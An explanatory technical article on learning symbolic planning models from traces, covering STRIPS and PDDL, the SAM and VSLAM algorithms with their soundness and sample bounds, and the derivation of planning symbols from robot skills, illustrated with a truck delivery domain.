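# Learning symbolic planning models from interaction, and how far the learned models can be trusted

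## What is a symbolic planning model, and why learn one?

A symbolic planning model describes an environment as a set of facts, each true or false, and a set of rules for what each action requires and what it changes. Given such a model, a starting state and a goal, a program called a planner can search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For most of the field's history, people wrote these models by hand. Learning a model means that a program instead works it out from logs of past actions, camera images, sensor readings or text.

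The format comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which described a problem solver for a robot that had to find its way around and push boxes. The name is short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. An earlier system had treated planning as theorem proving and needed a separate axiom for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the fact that driving the robot across the room does not move the boxes. Nilsson and Fikes dropped those axioms. Each of their actions has preconditions, a list of statements to add, and a list of statements to delete, and whatever is on neither list stays as it was. The name STRIPS now refers to this way of writing rules rather than to the program.

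*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) introduced the Planning Domain Definition Language to give every entrant in a 1998 planning competition a notation they could all read. PDDL is still the standard input language for planners. Work on learning action models from recorded actions is older, and *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) cites papers on it from 1994 and 1995.

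### A truck with three actions

One example is a small delivery world, a simplified version of a standard competition problem called logistics. Its objects are trucks, packages and places. Two predicates (named properties or relations) are enough to describe it: at(thing, place) holds when a truck or package is at a place, and in(package, truck) holds when a package is in a truck. A state lists every true fact, and any fact not on the list is false.

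The action model has three rules. In the table, t stands for any truck, p for any package, and x and y for two different places.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(t, x, y) | at(t, x) | at(t, y) | at(t, x) |
| load(p, t, x) | at(p, x) and at(t, x) | in(p, t) | at(p, x) |
| unload(p, t, x) | in(p, t) and at(t, x) | at(p, x) | in(p, t) |

Suppose the truck and one package are both at the depot, and the goal is at(package1, shop). Three steps are enough.

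| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | at(truck1, depot), at(package1, depot) |
| 1 | load(package1, truck1, depot) | at(truck1, depot), in(package1, truck1) |
| 2 | move(truck1, depot, shop) | at(truck1, shop), in(package1, truck1) |
| 3 | unload(package1, truck1, shop) | at(truck1, shop), at(package1, shop) |

In step 2, in(package1, truck1) stays true under the STRIPS convention because the rule for move doesn't mention packages. This works because of the choice of predicates. If the model recorded a loaded package by its location instead of using the in predicate, every move would have to update the location of everything on board. Ghallab and colleagues' introductory example has this problem, with a briefcase that takes its contents along from home to office. They need a conditional effect to express it ("if the object is inside, it moves too"), which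 a planner limited to plain STRIPS cannot handle.

A planner finds the three steps by search. Loading the package and driving off without it are the only actions whose preconditions are met in the start state. The planner works out the state each would produce, checks which actions are possible from there, and continues until it reaches a state that contains the goal. This world has six reachable states (two positions for the truck, three for the package), so any search method will work. Larger worlds need planners that estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the ones that seem closest first.

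### Lifted and grounded rules

The rules in the table are lifted, meaning that they use variables and so apply to any truck, package or place. Replacing the variables with particular objects gives a grounded action such as load(package1, truck1, depot). With five objects (one truck, two packages and two places), the three rules yield ten grounded actions, and there are 18 possible states. With fifty objects (say five trucks, thirty packages and fifteen places), the same three rules yield 5,550 grounded actions, and there are roughly 10^45 possible states.

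This is why a lifted model learned with five objects can work for fifty. When a lifted learner sees package1 loaded onto truck1 at the depot, and later package2 loaded onto the same truck at the shop, it replaces the names with p, t and x and counts both events as evidence about a single rule. A learner that works with grounded actions treats them as two unrelated actions and learns nothing about a package it has never seen. Juba and colleagues point out that a grounded model of a world with eight toy blocks is useless once there are nine. They also prove that the number of recordings their lifted learner needs depends on the size of the lifted model, not on the number of objects. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) describes problems that share the same predicates and lifted actions but may differ in their starting states, goals and numbers of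 objects.

The transfer works only if loading depends on nothing except the package, the truck and the place. If the truck can hold only ten packages, a learner that never saw more than two will produce a rule with no load limit, which will be wrong in the larger world. Even a correct rule can be hard to plan with. Many planners begin by writing out every grounded action. *Lifted Successor Generation in Numeric Planning* (2025) reports that this works well on many existing benchmarks but can make the problem exponentially larger, sometimes too large for memory.

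### Why learn the model

Planning models are usually learned because writing them by hand is slow and error-prone. Juba and colleagues call it "a notoriously hard knowledge-engineering task", and Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, count it among the main bottlenecks to getting planners used. In the truck domain, for example, if at(p, x) is missing from the last column for load, a loaded package is both in the truck and still at the depot. A planner will then treat a goal of having the package at the depot as satisfied even after the truck has driven off with it.

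The test problems in this literature do not show the difficulty well, because most are domains that somebody has already written out by hand. The four that Aineto and Scala use have four to six actions and five to eight predicates. Such domains are hard to avoid, because researchers need a known correct model to compare the learned one with, but the case for learning is stronger where no one already has the rules.

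A second advantage is that the same model can be reused for different goals. PDDL separates the domain (the predicates and actions) from the problem (the objects, the start and the goal), and Ghallab and colleagues meant the domain to express only the "physics" of a world, with no advice about which action serves which purpose. If tomorrow's task is to bring the package back, the three rules stay the same and only the problem changes. The truck and the package now start at the shop, and the goal is at(package1, depot). An agent that has learned to act for one purpose by trial and error, without any model, has nothing comparable to reuse for the next.

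A learned model also benefits from improvements in planners. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) got 29 planners from competitions between 1998 and 2023 running on modern machines and gave them all the same problems from 42 domains, with thirty minutes and four gigabytes of memory for each. The best planner from the 1998 competition solved 42 problems. The best from 2000 solved 537, the best from 2008 solved 644, and the best from 2023 solved 953. Recent planners are not better on every domain (on one from 2002, a planner from that year still solves about twice as many problems), but a model in standard PDDL can be given to any planner that supports the features it uses.

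Finally, people can read the rules. Someone who knows deliveries can look at the load rule and see that a line is missing, without running anything. This is easy when a predicate has a familiar name like `at`, but one that a program has invented and labelled `p17` may take some work to interpret.

Most learned models of environments today are neural world models, which are networks trained to predict the next observation (an image, or a compressed code for one) from the current observation and an action. They need no list of predicates and do not assume that the world divides into neat facts, which helps with camera images or with outcomes that vary by chance. An agent can plan with such a model by predicting the results of different action sequences and picking the best. But the network contains no explicit preconditions or effects. What it has learned about loading is spread over its weights,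 so a person cannot look it up and a PDDL planner cannot use it. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, describe such models as opaque and propositional (lacking variables that range over objects). They work on the symbolic side themselves, and they make the same criticism of networks that output STRIPS rules from images, so using STRIPS as the output format does not by itself make a model readable or general.

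### What a learner can start from

The difficulty of learning depends mostly on how many of the symbols the learner is given. In the easiest case, it is given all of them, including the predicates, and has to learn only the rules. The table of the three-step plan above is an example of a state-action trace, which records each action and the full list of facts that were true before and after it. Some traces also include failed actions, such as trying to load a package at a place where the truck is not, and these help determine the preconditions.

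Without its right-hand column, that table is an action trace, which lists only the names and arguments of the actions. A learner can still infer a good deal about the facts from the order of the actions. No package is ever loaded twice without being unloaded in between, so there must be some fact about the package that loading makes false and unloading makes true again. Gösgens and colleagues object that even such traces give the learner too much information. An entry like load(package1, truck1, depot) lists the place, although the package can only be in one place anyway, and whoever chose to record that argument already knew something about the hidden rules. In many simulated environments, the agent has only commands without arguments, such as "right" or "pick".

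A robot usually starts with sensor readings and a set of ready-made skills, or options, and has to find out which facts about the world determine whether a skill will work. Other learners start with images, sometimes with the predicates and action names supplied, as in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026). The learner then has to work out which facts hold in each image and what the rules are. If the predicates aren't supplied, the learner has to create them from pixels, and they may not match the ones a person would choose.

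Language models can produce a planning model without recorded experience to start from. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), a language model writes the PDDL from a description of the domain in ordinary language. One way to correct the result is to run plans known to work in the true domain through the generated one. If an action's preconditions are not met, or the goal is still false at the end of a plan, the language model gets an error message and writes a new version. A language model can also write a code world model, a program that computes the next state from the current state and an action. Such a program can express things that STRIPS cannot, but a standard planner can't extract preconditions and effects from it.

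### Two ways to fail

A learned model can cause a planner to produce a plan that does not work, or to find no plan when one exists.

If the learned rule for load lacks the precondition at(t, x), the planner may propose loading a package at the depot while the truck is at the shop, and the plan will fail at that step. Now suppose the world also has a predicate open(place), and every loading in the recordings happened at an open place. A cautious learner will make open(x) a precondition. If the depot is closed but loading there is still possible, the planner will wrongly report that the package cannot be delivered. The learner cannot tell from the recordings alone whether open(x) belongs in the rule, so it risks missing valid plans if it keeps the precondition and producing plans that fail if it drops it.

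Aineto and Scala define the two properties exactly. Let T(M) be the set of transitions that a model M permits, where a transition is a state, an action and the resulting state, and let M* be the true model. Then M is sound if T(M) ⊆ T(M*), meaning that every transition it permits can really happen, and complete if T(M) ⊇ T(M*), meaning that it permits every transition that can really happen. Every plan from a sound model therefore works in the true world, and every plan that works in the true world is also a plan in a complete model. Juba and colleagues call a sound action model "safe".

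A model can be sound or complete and still be useless. For example, a model that requires every fact and its opposite as preconditions is sound because it permits no actions, and a model in which any action can lead to any state is complete. If a problem can be solved, a complete model allows at least one plan that works, but the planner may well return a different plan that fails. If a complete model allows no plan, the problem has no solution.

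Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, chose soundness and accepted that their planner would sometimes fail to find a plan for a solvable problem. Whether a faulty plan is worse than no plan depends on what happens after a mistake. An agent in a simulator can try an action, see it fail and correct its rule. Juba and colleagues are concerned with cases where the consequences of a failed action are too serious, or where the agent cannot replan during execution.

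## If the symbols are given, can an agent learn a model whose plans never fail?

An agent can learn a model whose plans never fail if the world follows STRIPS-style rules and the traces show every fact that matters. Safe Action Model (SAM) learning does this using only traces of plans that succeeded, so the agent never has to try an action that might fail. Stern and Juba worked out the principle for grounded actions, and Juba and colleagues extended it to lifted ones. Stern and Juba give the example of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body. If a plan failed, the robots probably could not make a new one, and the patient would stay ill.

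### Learning the truck rules

SAM works with literals, which are facts or their negations, such as at(t, x) and not at(t, x). For each action, SAM considers only literals whose arguments are parameters of that action. For move(t, x, y), these are at(t, x), at(t, y) and their negations. This excludes in(package, truck), because move has no package parameter.

At the start, every candidate literal is a precondition of the action and the action has no effects. Since no state contains both a fact and its negation, this first model permits nothing. SAM then goes through the recorded steps one at a time and does two things with each:

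- It deletes every precondition that was false just before the action. The action worked anyway, so it cannot require that literal.
- It adds as an effect every literal that was false before the action and true after it. In a STRIPS world nothing changes unless the action changes it.

Juba and colleagues illustrate this with three short traces from a truck domain almost identical to the one above. The traces involve one truck, one package and three places (a depot, a shop and a yard). In trace 1, the truck and the package start at the depot, and the truck drives to the shop and then to the yard without the package. In trace 2, both start at the depot again, but the truck loads the package before driving to the shop. In trace 3, the truck starts at the depot and the package at the shop. The truck drives to the shop, loads the package, drives to the yard and unloads it.

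The table shows what SAM learns the first time it meets each action.

| Recorded step | Preconditions deleted | Preconditions left | Effects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1: move(truck1, depot, shop) | not at(t, x); at(t, y) | at(t, x); not at(t, y) | at(t, y); not at(t, x) |
| Trace 2: load(package1, truck1, depot) | not at(p, x); not at(t, x); in(p, t) | at(p, x); at(t, x); not in(p, t) | in(p, t); not at(p, x) |
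| Trace 3: unload(package1, truck1, yard) | at(p, x); not at(t, x); not in(p, t) | not at(p, x); at(t, x); in(p, t) | at(p, x); not in(p, t) |

The other steps change nothing. The result matches the handwritten rules except that each action has one extra precondition, such as not at(t, y) for move. These preconditions are harmless because a truck at one place is never also at another. Trace 3 contains all three actions, so it would have been enough by itself.

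Stern and Juba's grounded version needs more evidence. When a trace shows the truck driving from one place to another, it makes the package's position at that moment a precondition of the drive. It removes this precondition only after another trace shows the same drive with the package elsewhere.

### Why the plans work

The definition of a safe model compares the learned model M with the true model M*. Let pre_M(a) be the preconditions that M gives for a grounded action a, and let a_M(s) be the state that M predicts after a in state s. Juba and colleagues call M safe if, for every state s and every grounded action a:

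pre_M(a) ⊆ s implies both pre_M*(a) ⊆ s and a_M(s) = a_M*(s).

This is soundness applied to one action at a time. Whenever the learned model permits an action, the action is possible and has exactly the predicted result.

The proof that SAM returns a safe model starts by showing that, throughout learning, the learned preconditions include all the true ones and the learned effects are all true effects. Both hold at the start, when every literal is a precondition and there are no effects. Afterwards, SAM deletes a precondition only when the action has succeeded without it, which cannot happen with a true precondition. It adds a literal as an effect only when the action has changed it, which happens only if the literal is a true effect. So if the learned preconditions hold in a state, the true ones hold as well and the action is possible.

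SAM can also miss some of an action's effects, but this does not make its plans fail. Suppose that loading also switches on the truck's warning lights, and that the lights were already on at every recorded loading. Because they never change in the data, SAM leaves "lights on" out of the learned effects of load. But it also keeps "lights on" as a precondition, because the lights were on before every recorded loading. The learned model therefore permits loading only when the lights are already on, so the missing effect makes no difference. The same holds for any missed effect: if the literal had been false before even one recorded use of the action, it would have been true afterwards, and SAM would have added it to the effects.

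A model that permits no actions is safe but useless, so it also matters how much a safe model permits. Juba and colleagues prove that SAM's model is the most permissive one that the traces can justify. SAM keeps a precondition only if it held before every recorded use of the action, so the traces can't rule out that the action requires it. A learner that dropped the precondition would therefore permit the action in states where it might fail.

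SAM learns the most permissive model that is sound with respect to every model consistent with the traces. Aineto and Scala require soundness with respect to all of these models because any of them could be the true one. The learned model therefore permits exactly the transitions that all the consistent models share. Juba and colleagues word the theorem less exactly, saying that no model that is safe and consistent with the traces is more permissive than SAM's. But the true model is itself safe and consistent with the traces, and it may permit much more.

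### How many traces are enough

A safe model may still be too restrictive for the problem at hand. Juba and colleagues put a bound on the chance of this. They assume a fixed source of solvable problems (a probability distribution), and each trace records a working plan for a problem drawn at random from that source. It is then enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε)(2 ln 3 · Σ + ln(1/δ))

traces, where:

- m is the number of traces.
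- ε is the acceptable probability that a new problem from the same source has no solution in the learned model.
- δ is the acceptable probability that the traces are so unrepresentative that the promise about ε fails.
- Σ is the number of ways to fill the places of each predicate with parameters of each action, added up over all pairs of a predicate F and an action A. Each pair contributes the product, over all types t, of arity(A, t)^arity(F, t), where arity(A, t) is the number of parameters of type t that the action has and arity(F, t) is the number that the predicate has.

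The formula comes from counting models. In an action's preconditions, each candidate fact can be present, negated or absent. The same is true of its effects, so there are 3^(2Σ) possible models. A model is bad if more than a fraction ε of the plans from this source contain a step that it forbids. SAM can return a particular bad model only if none of the m traces contains such a step, because one such step would have made SAM delete the precondition that forbids it. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). Multiplying by the number of models and requiring the result to be at most δ gives the bound.

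For the truck domain, Juba and colleagues count two predicates, at(truck, place) and one for a package being on a truck. The parameters of move can fill in at(truck, place) in two ways, because move has two places, while those of load and unload can each fill it in one way. The second predicate can't be filled in with the parameters of move, but can be filled in one way each for load and unload. The total, Σ, is therefore 6. With ε and δ both at 5%, the bound is 20 × (2 × 1.0986 × 6 + 2.9957) ≈ 323.6, so 324 traces are enough. This count leaves out at(package, place), which their rules for load and unload also use. Including it raises Σ to 8 and the number of traces to 412.

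Increasing confidence adds far fewer traces than increasing coverage. Starting from 324 traces, lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the number to 402, but lowering ε from 5% to 1% raises it to 1,618.

This bound does not depend on the number of objects, but Stern and Juba's bound for grounded actions does: m ≥ (2 ln d)(|A|/ε)(|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)), where |A| is the number of grounded actions, |X| the number of variables that describe a state, and d the largest number of values that a variable can take. One truck, one package and three places give twelve grounded actions and two variables with at most four values. With ε and δ again at 5%, the bound is about 7,260 traces, and it grows with every additional truck, package or place.

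In experiments, SAM needed far fewer traces than either bound. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from planning competitions, adding one recorded step at a time until the learned model was equivalent to the true one. One trace was enough in eleven domains, and the twelfth, about parking cars, took two. SAM needed between one step, in a sliding-tile puzzle, and 72, in the largest parking problem. They also ran FAMA, an earlier algorithm that looks for any model consistent with the traces and does not guarantee safety. FAMA never needed fewer steps than SAM, and on a problem with two robots on a five-by-four floor it needed 52 where SAM needed 16.

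The gap between two traces and 324 has several causes. The bound must hold for any source of problems, including one whose plans rarely use some action or always use it in similar states. It also ignores trace length, although a single competition plan may use the same action many times in different situations. Finally, each action in these domains has few candidate literals, because its parameters already identify the relevant objects. Aineto and Scala found that in four standard domains, plans after the second problem provided no new examples. To make the test harder, they gave the actions superfluous parameters, which produced 10 to 30 times as many distinct examples.

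Juba and colleagues also stopped the experiment as soon as the learned model was correct, which they could check because they had the true model. A user without the true model cannot tell whether two traces were enough, so the bound is useful to them even though it is usually far too high.

### What SAM assumes

The proofs depend on the following assumptions:

- Each action has one definite result in each state.
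- The traces record every fact in every state, without errors, along with the name and arguments of each action.
- The given predicates are sufficient to state the true rules.
- Preconditions and effects are plain lists of literals, without "or" and without conditional effects.
- Whenever an action occurs, its parameters stand for different objects.

Juba and colleagues consider such assumptions reasonable for video games and other digital environments, and for warehouses with reliable sensors. In other settings, a "safe" model can produce plans that fail, for example when a truck holds only ten packages but no predicate records how full it is. Later work drops some of the assumptions, but this involves trade-offs.

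A trace can be ambiguous when an action uses the same object twice. Suppose an action tour(t, x, y) marks places as visited, and the only recorded example is tour(truck1, depot, depot), after which visited(depot) is true. The action may mark its first place, its second place or both. Juba and colleagues' extended version of SAM stores this ambiguity as "visited(x) or visited(y) is an effect" and resolves it if a later trace rules out one of the two. Until then, it replaces the action with two restricted copies whose results are certain, one for tours that start and end at the same place and one for tours between two places already visited. The model remains safe and as permissive as the traces allow, but the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of unresolved ambiguities.

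Some actions have conditional effects, which occur only when a certain condition holds. A flu medicine, for example, may cure every patient but also cause an allergic reaction in those with a rare blood type. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) extends SAM to such actions. The learner must be given n, the largest number of literals a condition can contain, and it assumes that only one condition triggers each result of an action. The paper's bound on the number of traces grows exponentially with n. For a domain with ten facts and three actions, and with ε and δ at 5%, the bound is about 46,000 traces if conditions contain one literal and about 615,000 if they contain two.

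Mordoch and colleagues also prove that no safe learner can avoid this exponential growth. Any combination of facts that the traces don't cover might trigger a harmful effect, so a safe learner has to forbid the action when such a combination holds. Real benchmarks are much easier than this worst case. In most of the six domains they tried, a few observations were enough to learn a model that solved the test problems.

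Actions that depend on quantities such as fuel levels or worker counts need numeric preconditions, such as "at least one worker". *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) treats the values before each recorded use of an action as a point in space. It permits the action only inside the convex hull of these points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. This is safe if the true preconditions are linear inequalities, because the region they describe also has no dents or holes and so must contain the hull. The method learns the action's effects by linear regression.

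In one domain, moving workers between farms requires at least one worker at the first farm. If every recorded move started from a farm with 1 to 11 workers, the learned rule will forbid a move from a farm with 12. The first algorithm, N-SAM, also needs n + 1 suitably different observations of an action with n numeric variables before it permits the action. An improved version, N-SAM*, permits the action after one observation, but at first only when the variables have the same values as in that observation.

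The numeric version is slower and also has weaker guarantees. If a precondition compares two quantities, as in x ≤ y, no safe learner can guarantee that any fixed number of traces will be enough to solve most problems. Rounding also causes small errors in the learned effects, which add up along a plan and may make a later step impossible.

**Missing observations.** *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) gives two algorithms for traces that show only some of the facts in each state. The simpler one applies SAM's rules to a literal only when the trace shows it immediately before and after the action, so gaps in the trace leave it with less evidence. The learned models are still safe, and Le and colleagues report that their algorithms often outperform FAMA.

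When actions have random results, no model can guarantee that a plan will succeed. In *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, Juba and Stern (2022) aim for plans that succeed at least almost as often as whoever produced the traces. They assume that chance affects each part of the state independently. Recordings can also contain errors. Juba and colleagues expect that SAM could cope with random errors if every fact had the same error rate or the rates were known, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. They think safe learning is impossible if the environment is also random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts. A true precondition that the sensors sometimes misread would look the same as a fact that merely tends to be true when the action succeeds.

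### The price of caution

The main objection to SAM is that its models can rule out tasks that the agent could easily do. Suppose that the predicate open(place) makes no difference to any action. The depot and the shop are open, and the yard is closed. In the three traces above, every drive and every loading starts at an open place, and the only unloading happens at the closed yard. SAM therefore learns that a truck can leave only an open place and can unload only at a closed one. With this model, a planner cannot find a way to deliver a package from the depot to the shop, because the shop is open.

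The same thing happens in real tests. In a domain with Mars rovers, Mordoch and colleagues found that after 80 traces the learned model let a rover report rock data only if it had equipment for analysing soil. Every rover that reported rock data in the traces happened to have that equipment.

Such mistakes become rare as traces accumulate. The learner drops the false precondition once a trace includes an unloading at an open place. That will happen soon unless such deliveries are rare, in which case the false precondition will seldom matter. The sample bound makes this argument precise, but only for new problems from the same source as the traces. The model's plans are safe on problems from any source, though, as long as the rules of the world stay the same.

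Mordoch and colleagues compared their safe numeric learners with PlanMiner, which does not guarantee safety. In the rover domain, after 80 traces, PlanMiner's model permitted an action in 86% of the cases where it was possible, while the safe models did so in only 44%. PlanMiner mostly solved more test problems in that domain, and in the depot and truck-driver domains. But it also produced plans that could not be carried out, on average for 36% of the rover problems, 75% of the farm problems and 100% of the sailing problems. The safe models produced no such plans in any domain, and they solved more problems than PlanMiner in four of the ten. PlanMiner may be the better choice for a simulated rover, but not when a failed plan would mean losing a real one.

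SAM models have two further limitations. First, a SAM model doesn't improve through its own use. The agent acts only when all the learned preconditions hold, so its own traces can never show that one of them is unnecessary. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a human operator. Second, when the planner finds no plan, the user cannot tell whether the task is impossible or the model is too strict. Stern and Juba give a formula for the probability that such a task is solvable. If 90% of problems are solvable and the model fails on 5% of those, 31% of the problems left without a plan are solvable.

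### Learning from failed actions

Aineto and Scala address the second limitation by using failed actions as well as successful ones. Their algorithm, VSLAM, keeps track of every model consistent with the examples. There are too many to list, so for each action it stores only the strictest possibilities, which form SAM's model, and the most permissive ones. Everything in between is also consistent. This is the "version space" method, which Tom Mitchell introduced in 1977 for learning in general.

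The permissive end starts with no preconditions, and failures add them. Suppose VSLAM has seen one successful loading, so the candidate preconditions for load are at(p, x), at(t, x) and not in(p, t). An attempt to load a package at the depot then fails when the package is there but the truck is at the shop. Only at(t, x) was false, so it must be a precondition. If two candidates had been false, either could have caused the failure, and VSLAM would keep both explanations until another example ruled one out.

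Aineto and Scala build a complete model, which allows every transition allowed by any model consistent with the examples. They prove that no complete model can be tighter, given the same examples. A planner can use it together with SAM's model. If SAM's model yields a plan, the plan will work. If even the complete model yields no plan, the task is impossible. If only the complete model yields one, the task may or may not be solvable, but an agent that can tolerate a failure has a plan worth trying. However, the complete model needs preconditions with alternatives and actions with several possible results, which a planner for plain STRIPS cannot handle.

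Aineto and Scala tested how accurately the two models classified actions as possible or impossible in four domains, but did not use the models to plan. The complete model was generally more accurate with few examples, and SAM's model overtook it as examples accumulated. SAM's model did better where actions have strict preconditions, as in stacking blocks, while the complete model did better in the lift and satellite domains.

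If the strict and permissive ends meet, VSLAM has found the true model and can report it. In the truck domain, the ends never meet for load. Testing whether not in(p, t) is a true precondition would require trying to load a package that is both at the depot and in the truck, and no such state exists. The remaining uncertainty is harmless, but it means VSLAM may never be able to report that it has finished, even when the learned model is right in every state that can occur.

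Finding that no model fits all the examples is more useful than finding one that does, because it shows that either the recordings contain errors or the true rules cannot be written in the form that VSLAM assumes. For example, if a truck could hold only ten packages, loading an eleventh would fail even with the truck and the package both in the right place, and no set of preconditions built from the predicates `at` and `in` could explain the failure. VSLAM would detect the problem the first time this happened, but it could not supply the missing predicate.

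## Which symbols does an agent need, given the skills it has?

An agent needs symbols for the facts that determine which of its skills it can use next. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) derives this for an agent that starts with sensor readings and ready-made skills but no predicates. With SAM and VSLAM, by contrast, a person must choose the predicates.

A robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock might be a dot on a small grid, a dot on a huge grid, or a real machine with cameras and many joints. If it has to plan every small movement, the task gets much harder from one world to the next. But if it has skills in each world for approaching the key, picking it up, approaching the lock and using the key, those skills handle most of the detail, and the robot can plan in all three worlds with the same four true-or-false facts: whether it is near the key,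 whether it holds the key, whether it is next to the lock and whether the lock is open.

The symbols an agent needs depend on its skills. In the same room, a robot whose skills drive it to the middle of a wall needs symbols such as "at the left wall", while a robot that follows the walls until it reaches a corner or a door needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner".

### Options and images

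The usual formal description of a skill is an option. An option o has three parts:

- The initiation set I_o contains the states in which the option can start.
- The policy π_o chooses the motor commands while the option runs.
- The termination condition β_o gives the probability of stopping in each state.

A low-level state is a list of numbers, such as positions and joint angles. A symbol names a set of these states, called the symbol's grounding. For example, "at the table" names every state in which the robot is close enough to the table. Konidaris and colleagues assume that the agent can tell whether an option can start in its current state, but does not know in advance all the states in which it can start (the option's initiation set).

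To plan, the agent also needs to know where an option can take it. The image of an option o from a set of states X contains every state in which the agent might end up:

Im(X, o) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X}.

The word has nothing to do with pictures here.

### Testing a plan

Suppose the agent is somewhere in a set of states Z and wants to run option o₁ and then option o₂. It can be certain of starting o₁ only if every state in Z is in the initiation set of o₁. Afterwards it is somewhere in Z₁ = Im(Z, o₁), so it can be certain of starting o₂ only if all of Z₁ is in the initiation set of o₂. For a plan of n options, let Z₀ = Z and Z_j = Im(Z_{j−1}, o_j). The plan is certain to run to the end exactly when

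Z_{j−1} ⊆ I_{o_j} for every j from 1 to n.

Konidaris and colleagues apply the same test to goals by ending the plan with a dummy option that can start only in a goal state.

In the truck world, suppose that driving to the depot leaves the truck anywhere within two metres of the loading bay, and that loading works within three metres. Loading then works wherever the truck stops, so the plan passes the test. If loading works only within one metre, the plan fails, even if the truck usually stops close enough.

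The test uses only initiation sets and images, so an agent that can represent both has the symbols it needs to judge any plan. The test is also an "if and only if" condition, so any other correct test must give the same result for every pair of successive options. An agent that uses one symbol for two states will misjudge some plan if loading works in only one of them. Konidaris and colleagues therefore call these symbols both necessary and sufficient.

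Strictly, the argument shows only that the agent needs the answers to the subset questions, not the exact images. An image can be replaced with a different set if every answer stays the same. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, characterise the minimum for agents that also collect rewards. They group two histories of observations together if the same skills are available after both, and if each skill then has the same expected reward and the same chance of leading to each group (with a discount for longer skills). They prove that every fixed set of skills has a unique coarsest grouping of this kind.

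Huang and colleagues also prove that a valid grouping stays valid when the agent replaces its skills with chains of those skills, and the chains may permit a coarser grouping. For example, a driver who plans turn by turn must track the current lane, but one with a reliable skill for getting to the grocery store needs to know only roughly where in the city the car is. However, a driver with only that skill cannot plan to stop halfway.

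### Skills with simple images

Some images cannot be described compactly. For example, if an option sends every starting state to its own arbitrary end state, describing its images requires an endless list of paired start and end states. Konidaris and colleagues therefore look for skills whose images have a simple form.

The simplest skills are subgoal options, which bring the agent to the same set of states wherever it starts. Let Effect(o) be the set of all states in which option o can end. Under the strong subgoal condition, Im(X, o) = Effect(o) for every set of starting states X in the initiation set. Under the weak condition, the two sets may differ, but the difference never changes which options can start next. For example, a robot hand may stop slightly to the left or right of a button depending on where it came from, but it can press the button either way.

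If all skills are subgoal options, the whole planning model is a graph. Each option is a point, and an arrow leads from one option to another if the effect set of the first lies inside the initiation set of the second. The agent can then plan by finding a path, without looking at its sensor readings again. However, it can plan only for goals that contain the whole effect set of some option.

A subgoal option fixes the entire state, which is unrealistic in a room full of objects. Picking up a cup does not move the chairs. An abstract subgoal option changes only some of the variables, which make up its mask, and leaves the rest alone. Its image is

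Im(X, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Project(X, mask(o)),

where Project removes every restriction that X places on the variables in the mask. In other words, the agent forgets the old values of whatever the skill changes, adds the new values and keeps everything else. This is the STRIPS convention again, applied to sets of sensor states.

Many skills satisfy neither condition until the agent divides them up, a process Konidaris and colleagues call partitioning. The outcome of "walk through the door you are facing" depends on the door, so the agent treats it as a separate option for each door. Driving a truck must also be divided if the state consists of raw coordinates, because the mask is larger when the truck is loaded.

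Partitioning into a finite number of parts does not always work. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) proves that a finite set of abstract states can preserve everything about where the skills lead only if the strong subgoal condition holds, after partitioning where necessary. For other skills, the paper's method learns continuous abstract states, which a PDDL planner cannot use. The weak condition can be enough if the agent only needs to know whether a plan will run.

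### From recorded data to PDDL

Given a record of its skills in use, the agent builds a planning model in five steps:

1. **Partition.** It splits each option until the result no longer depends on where in a part the option started.
2. **Classify.** For each part, it learns the initiation set from states in which the option could or could not start, and the effect set from states in which it ended.
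3. **Factor.** It groups together variables that the same options change. If every option that changes a key's horizontal position also changes its vertical position, the two form one factor.
4. **Name.** For each option and each factor it changes, the agent creates a symbol for the values which that factor can have afterwards. It merges duplicates.
5. **Write the rules.** An option makes its own effect symbols true and makes older symbols for the same factors false. To find the preconditions, the agent goes through combinations of symbols and writes a rule for each one whose states all lie in the initiation set.

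With exact sets, the last three steps need no further data, only computation, though they can need a lot of it. Step 4 gives one symbol per factor only if the factors are independent, meaning that the value of one does not restrict the value of another. Otherwise the agent needs symbols for combinations of factors, and the number of these symbols can grow exponentially.

Konidaris and colleagues prove that the resulting model is correct if the initiation sets, effect sets and masks are exact. Under the strong condition, the abstract state predicted after any plan corresponds to exactly the set of states the agent could be in. Under the weak condition, that set may be wrong, but the model still correctly predicts whether each option can start. They call the first kind of model "sound" and the second "suitable". Both kinds accept a plan made of the given options exactly when it is certain to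 work, so both are sound and complete in the sense used in earlier sections.

### From sets to probabilities

Difficulties arise when the agent has to learn the sets. Konidaris and colleagues first built a model by hand for a simulated playroom, in which an agent moves a hand, an eye and a marker over objects such as buttons and a light switch. The method reduced 33 continuous features to 20 symbols, and a standard planner found a 13-step plan in under 3 milliseconds. A simple search directly over the sets took more than 3 seconds.

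The agent then learned the sets from 5,000 positive and negative examples for each option, but the results were too inexact to use. The skill that moves the hand to the green button stops within 0.05 units of it, and pressing works within exactly the same distance. But the learned classifier for pressing put the limit on one side at about 0.046. The hand can therefore stop outside the learned initiation set, so the subset test wrongly rules out moving to the button and then pressing it.

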